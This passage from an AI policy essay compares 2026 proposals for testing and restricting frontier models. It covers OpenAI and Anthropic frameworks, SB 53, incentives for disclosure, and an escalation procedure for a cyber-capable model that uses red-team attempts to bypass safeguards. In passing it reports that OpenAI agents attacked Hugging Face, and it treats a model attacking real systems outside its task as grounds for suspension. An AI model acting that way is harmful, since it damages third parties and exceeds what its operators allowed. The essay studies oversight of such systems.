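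In a clause-by-clause commentary with the same title, Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that the deadline makes the rule weakest when the centre is busiest. If the centre could test 12 models a year and developers submitted 20, eight would reach the public untested. A bill under discussion in June implied a budget of about $100 million a year, ten times what the centre now gets, but Khan expects a shortage of experts to limit testing more than a shortage of money. She suggests a missed deadline should trigger a short extension instead of automatic permission. She accepts that OpenAI's design keeps a single government censor from standing between a company and its customers. But disclosure would not stop a dangerous release, and paying damages afterwards would not undo a catastrophe.

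Eight days later, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed giving the government power to stop a release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the proposal to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private body would test models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protections against political favouritism. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations, much as sanctions rise in the pyramid. Two days after Anthropic published the framework, the government used export-control law to take the company's models offline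 without any of these protections.

On 30 November Amodei proposed extending the government's power to training and internal use, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful model to build its successors. A government agency could extend that period, and safety work would be exempt. According to UA.News, he would rather ban models above set capability levels that lack adequate safeguards than cap the computing power companies use to make progress.

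Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours later. They propose adjustable limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each limit, starting with evidence that people can monitor what the models do. They do not say who would enforce the limits.

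OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of *n* units a total probability of *P*, then

> perplexity = (1 ÷ *P*)^(1/*n*)

A model that gives each correct next unit of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower figures are better. But the figure depends on how the text is divided. If one lab splits a passage into 100 words and another splits it into 200 fragments, two models that give the passage the same total probability could score 4 and 2. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that labs' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI publishes. Perplexity would therefore be a weak basis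 for a legal limit unless an independent body ran the same test on every model.

### Whether to bind developers now

Some people would delay strict rules because they doubt that anyone knows enough to write them well. Singer and colleagues call the choice of when to regulate an "evidence dilemma", because early rules may entrench bad policies and late ones may leave people exposed. California's SB 53 follows their "trust but verify" strategy, in which developers design their own risk management and the state checks their claims. Singer and colleagues regard the law as a first step and want California to develop stronger evaluation and incident reporting.

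This strategy relies on developers disclosing how they make decisions. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and he doubts that any required risk report would be hard to game. The state may therefore be verifying a document that matters less inside the company than the company's own safety policy.

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that governments build their capacity before imposing substantial rules. Recruiting experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible powers all take years, so the paper urges governments to start immediately and spend almost without limit. It argues that, given the stakes, even a measure with a 95% chance of being useless could be worthwhile. Taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost, and the burden on companies would be negligible.

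They also worry that rules written too early will miss their target. One of their examples is a 1992 American law on home audio taping, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. Still, they accept that binding rules could become necessary once AI poses dire and visible risks to public safety. Their essay appeared in April, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

Amodei used to hold a similar view, supporting transparency laws while the risks were unclear, but by June he thought Mythos Preview had made the danger clear enough for binding rules. His dispute with Winter and Bullock is therefore largely about timing. The right time can also differ by risk. AISI's tests and the accidents of 2026 are enough evidence to justify mandatory cyber testing now. Khan notes that no agreed methods exist for measuring loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself, so a government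 should develop those methods before it relies on numerical limits for either.

### Whom the rules would favour

The US administration has preferred voluntary measures, such as those in its June executive order. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Winter and Bullock associate the writer Adam Thierer with the libertarian argument that enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards is enough. Supporters of this argument point to nuclear power, where strict regulation arguably caused deaths from air pollution by keeping dirtier fuels in use.

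Other critics think binding rules would protect the companies that propose them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that only companies with large legal teams could cope with such rules, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He also calls the regulator a single point of failure, because Amodei's explanation of how to control AI doesn't cover how to control the officials who could shut it down. Hot Air, a conservative site, claims that the likely evaluators have financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

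Anthropic has a lot at stake, having raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November. But its June framework would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). A small start-up would not face the rules until it had grown considerably. Khan's concern about OpenAI's plan also applies here, since testing could become a burden on a new company just as it begins to compete.

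The economist Alex Tabarrok responds to worries about regulatory capture by noting that it usually happens slowly and out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules openly. Openness helps, but the technical standards that officials write after a law passes may get much less attention. Khan makes this point about OpenAI's plan, arguing that a neutral law can still favour industry if companies shape the tests.

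People who distrust Amodei do not all want fewer rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but objects to letting a company that is winning the race set the pace. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's November essay by renewing his call for a ban on superintelligence.

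| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | What happens before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | The Commerce Department's centre and certified private assessors | The developer | Periodic assessments that can cover internal use, with no power to stop it |
| Anthropic, June | A government agency or authorised private bodies | The government | Mandatory tests and security standards |
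| Amodei, 30 November | The government or licensed bodies, with evaluators inside companies | The government | The government can also block training or internal use |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Not specified | Not specified | Companies show that safeguards are adequate before passing a capability limit |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, with state checks on its claims | The developer | Reports on risk from internal use |
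| Winter and Bullock | A stronger government body | Officials, if they later need the power | Government builds expertise and gathers information |
| Executive Order 14409 | The government, if the developer agrees | The developer, unless officials use another law | Up to 30 days of voluntary access |

Much of the disagreement is about whether it is worse for an official to block a safe model or for a company to release a dangerous one. What happens if nobody decides in time also matters. Under OpenAI's plan, the release goes ahead, so an overloaded evaluator has the same effect as one that found no danger.

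The plans also differ on who should run the tests and whether states can add rules. OpenAI prefers a civilian agency, while the White House put the National Security Agency in charge, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, while Amodei wants it to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed. Khan warns that if Congress removes the state laws before the federal centre can do its work, neither system will function in the meantime. Congress could avoid that gap by keeping the state rules in force until the centre has completed a set number of evaluations on time.

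### If disclosure can trigger an order

A developer that finds a flaw in its own model may hesitate to tell officials who can take the model offline. Let *r* be the chance that a report leads to an order, and *L*₁ the loss from that order. If the developer stays silent, let *q* be the chance that officials find the flaw anyway, *L*₂ the loss from an order at that point, and *F* the fine for concealment. A developer that considers only money will report if

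> *r* × *L*₁ < *q* × (*L*₂ + *F*)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an order restricting deployment would cost a developer $400 million. If the developer reports a flaw, there is a 50% chance of an order. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that officials find the flaw themselves and issue the order, but no fine for failing to report. The expected cost is $200 million for reporting and $80 million for silence, so the developer stays silent. Each remedy changes a different part of this calculation.

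| Remedy | What changes | Expected cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $200m | $80m |
| Separate agencies | Chance that a report leads to an order falls to 10% | $40m | $80m |
| Protected reporting | Loss from an order after a report falls to $100m | $50m | $80m |
| Mandatory access | Chance that officials find the flaw rises to 60% | $200m | $240m |
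| Fine for concealment | Fine of $700m | $200m | $220m |

American aviation uses **separate agencies** for investigation and enforcement. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot punish anyone, while the FAA writes and enforces the rules. Similarly, one AI body could receive reports but have no power to issue orders, and refer only imminent dangers to a second body that does. But developers may doubt that officials will keep the other information from the enforcement body, and referrals take time. This separation would not have prevented the Fable 5 order, because the warnings came from Amazon and other companies.

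**Protected reporting** also has an aviation precedent. Since 1976, NASA has collected safety reports from pilots and others on the FAA's behalf. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, except for accidents or crimes. The FAA can still ground a faulty aircraft. An AI law could protect a developer from fines for what it reports while letting officials restrict the model. Since losing the product would usually cost more than a fine, the developer should also get a short period to repair the flaw unless the danger is imminent.

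Such a law needs a clear definition of what to report. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, officials had not settled which incidents it covers.

**Mandatory access**, unlike the other remedies, lets outside evaluators look for flaws that the developer has not found. This matters because the calculation assumes that the developer already knows about the flaw, but a company that fears an order can avoid finding flaws by testing less. Whistleblower protection also helps, because it gives officials another source of information and is comparatively easy to write into law.

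Mandatory evaluation access should be the foundation for the most capable models because it does not rely on the developer's goodwill. Protected reporting can cover what evaluators miss or what changes after they leave. Keeping the agency that receives reports separate is also useful, provided it must pass on warnings of imminent danger immediately.

### An escalation procedure for a cyber-capable model

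Suppose a developer is 30 days from releasing a hosted model with strong hacking skills, and the government has the legal power to test and restrict it. The procedure below begins with a short hold, because delaying a release is easy to reverse and takes nothing away from existing users. All thresholds are examples.

| Step | Trigger | Evidence | Decision-maker | Deadline | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
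| 1. Notice | The developer's tests show that the model can attack a simulated network | Complete test records | Director of the evaluation centre | 3 days | The skill is below the published threshold |
| 2. Test and hold | The skill is above the threshold | 20 runs without safeguards; the same runs on the best open-weight model; attempts to bypass the safeguards | Director | 30 days, plus one extension of 14 days with published reasons | No run succeeds, the open-weight model does as well, or the safeguards withstand 80 hours of expert attack |
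| 3. Agreed repair | Evaluators bypass the safeguards within 80 hours | A bypass that a second team can reproduce | Director and developer, in writing | 16 days | New safeguards withstand 80 hours of attack |
| 4. Vetted users only | The repair fails or the developer refuses to make one | Written finding on the danger and the attempted repair | Minister | 60 days, renewable on a new finding | New safeguards pass, or an equally capable open-weight model appears |
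| 5. Suspension, including internal use | The model attacks a real system outside its task, users cause serious harm with it, or the developer blocks the evaluators | Logs or a record of the refusal, with a check by a second body | Minister, then a court | Same day; the order lapses after 14 days unless the court confirms it | Evaluators regain access and confirm that the cause is fixed |
| 6. Withdrawal | 90 days of suspension pass without a repair | Record of the failed repairs | Court, after a hearing | 30 days | The developer changes the model and starts again at step 1 |

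The procedure might run as follows. The developer notifies the centre on day 0, and the director orders a test on day 3. By day 28, the unguarded model has succeeded in 17 of 20 runs and the best open-weight model in only one. The evaluators have also bypassed the safeguards in 22 hours. On day 30 the developer agrees to repair the safeguards, but a second team bypasses the new ones after 61 hours.

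On day 46 the minister limits the model to vetted users, including hospitals and power companies. By day 95 the developer has built safeguards that withstand the full 80 hours, and it releases the model to everyone on day 98. Ordinary customers have waited 68 days longer than planned, and the vetted defenders have had a 52-day head start. At the $19 million a week assumed in the worked example, the delay costs about $185 million, or somewhat less because the vetted users had access for most of that time.

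A single success in 20 runs is enough to keep the model on hold because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. A model with a 10% success rate would still pass about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the threshold were three successes, it would pass about 68% of the time.

Officials don't have to take the steps in order. If the model attacks a real company during testing, they should stop those runs and go straight to suspension. They should also warn defenders as soon as they understand the danger, whatever step they have reached. They can pursue fines for concealment or refusing access separately, so a cooperative developer isn't punished just because its model is capable.

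For an open-weight release, officials have to rely mainly on the hold, because they can't recall the weights once they are published. Safeguards that users can remove shouldn't justify lifting the hold. The developer could publish only if the model without those safeguards couldn't complete the attack test or added nothing to what people could already download.

In the United States, the voluntary framework could support at most the notice, the test and an agreed repair, and each would need the developer's consent. Under the AI Act, the European Commission could take some version of most of the steps, but it could not always order a hold before release just because a model is capable.

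### Signs that a combination is failing

Secret criteria are an early warning sign, because developers can't prepare to meet them and courts can't easily tell whether officials treated two companies alike. A jump from an informal request to a total shutdown is also a bad sign unless officials can point to an emergency, because it suggests that they don't use the intermediate steps in practice.

Officials should track the share of serious findings that lead to a repair, a restriction or a published reason for doing nothing. If that share is close to zero, almost no one is responding to the evaluators' reports. The government should also publish how many models were released because a testing deadline expired. If that number rises, the centre needs more staff or the rule should stop allowing release by default when the deadline passes.

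One extension may give engineers time to finish a repair. If officials renew a restriction several times without a new test, either the conditions for lifting it cannot be met or nobody is working on them. If they keep extending the deadline for an agreed repair, the developer may be using negotiations to avoid a restriction.

A fall in the number of flaws developers report can be good news if outside evaluators also find fewer. If evaluators still find as many as before, developers have probably become less willing to report flaws, and officials should check whether recent orders have discouraged disclosure.

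Evaluators may also depend too heavily on the developer for access, computing power, income or future jobs. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, which is unsurprising because so few people have the necessary skills. Khan recommends cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest rules for the American centre, and suggests government staff could assess the few frontier developers directly instead of certifying private firms. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not fully delivered the employee-like access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. One sign of independence is that an evaluator has published a finding the developer disliked and still received the same access the next time.
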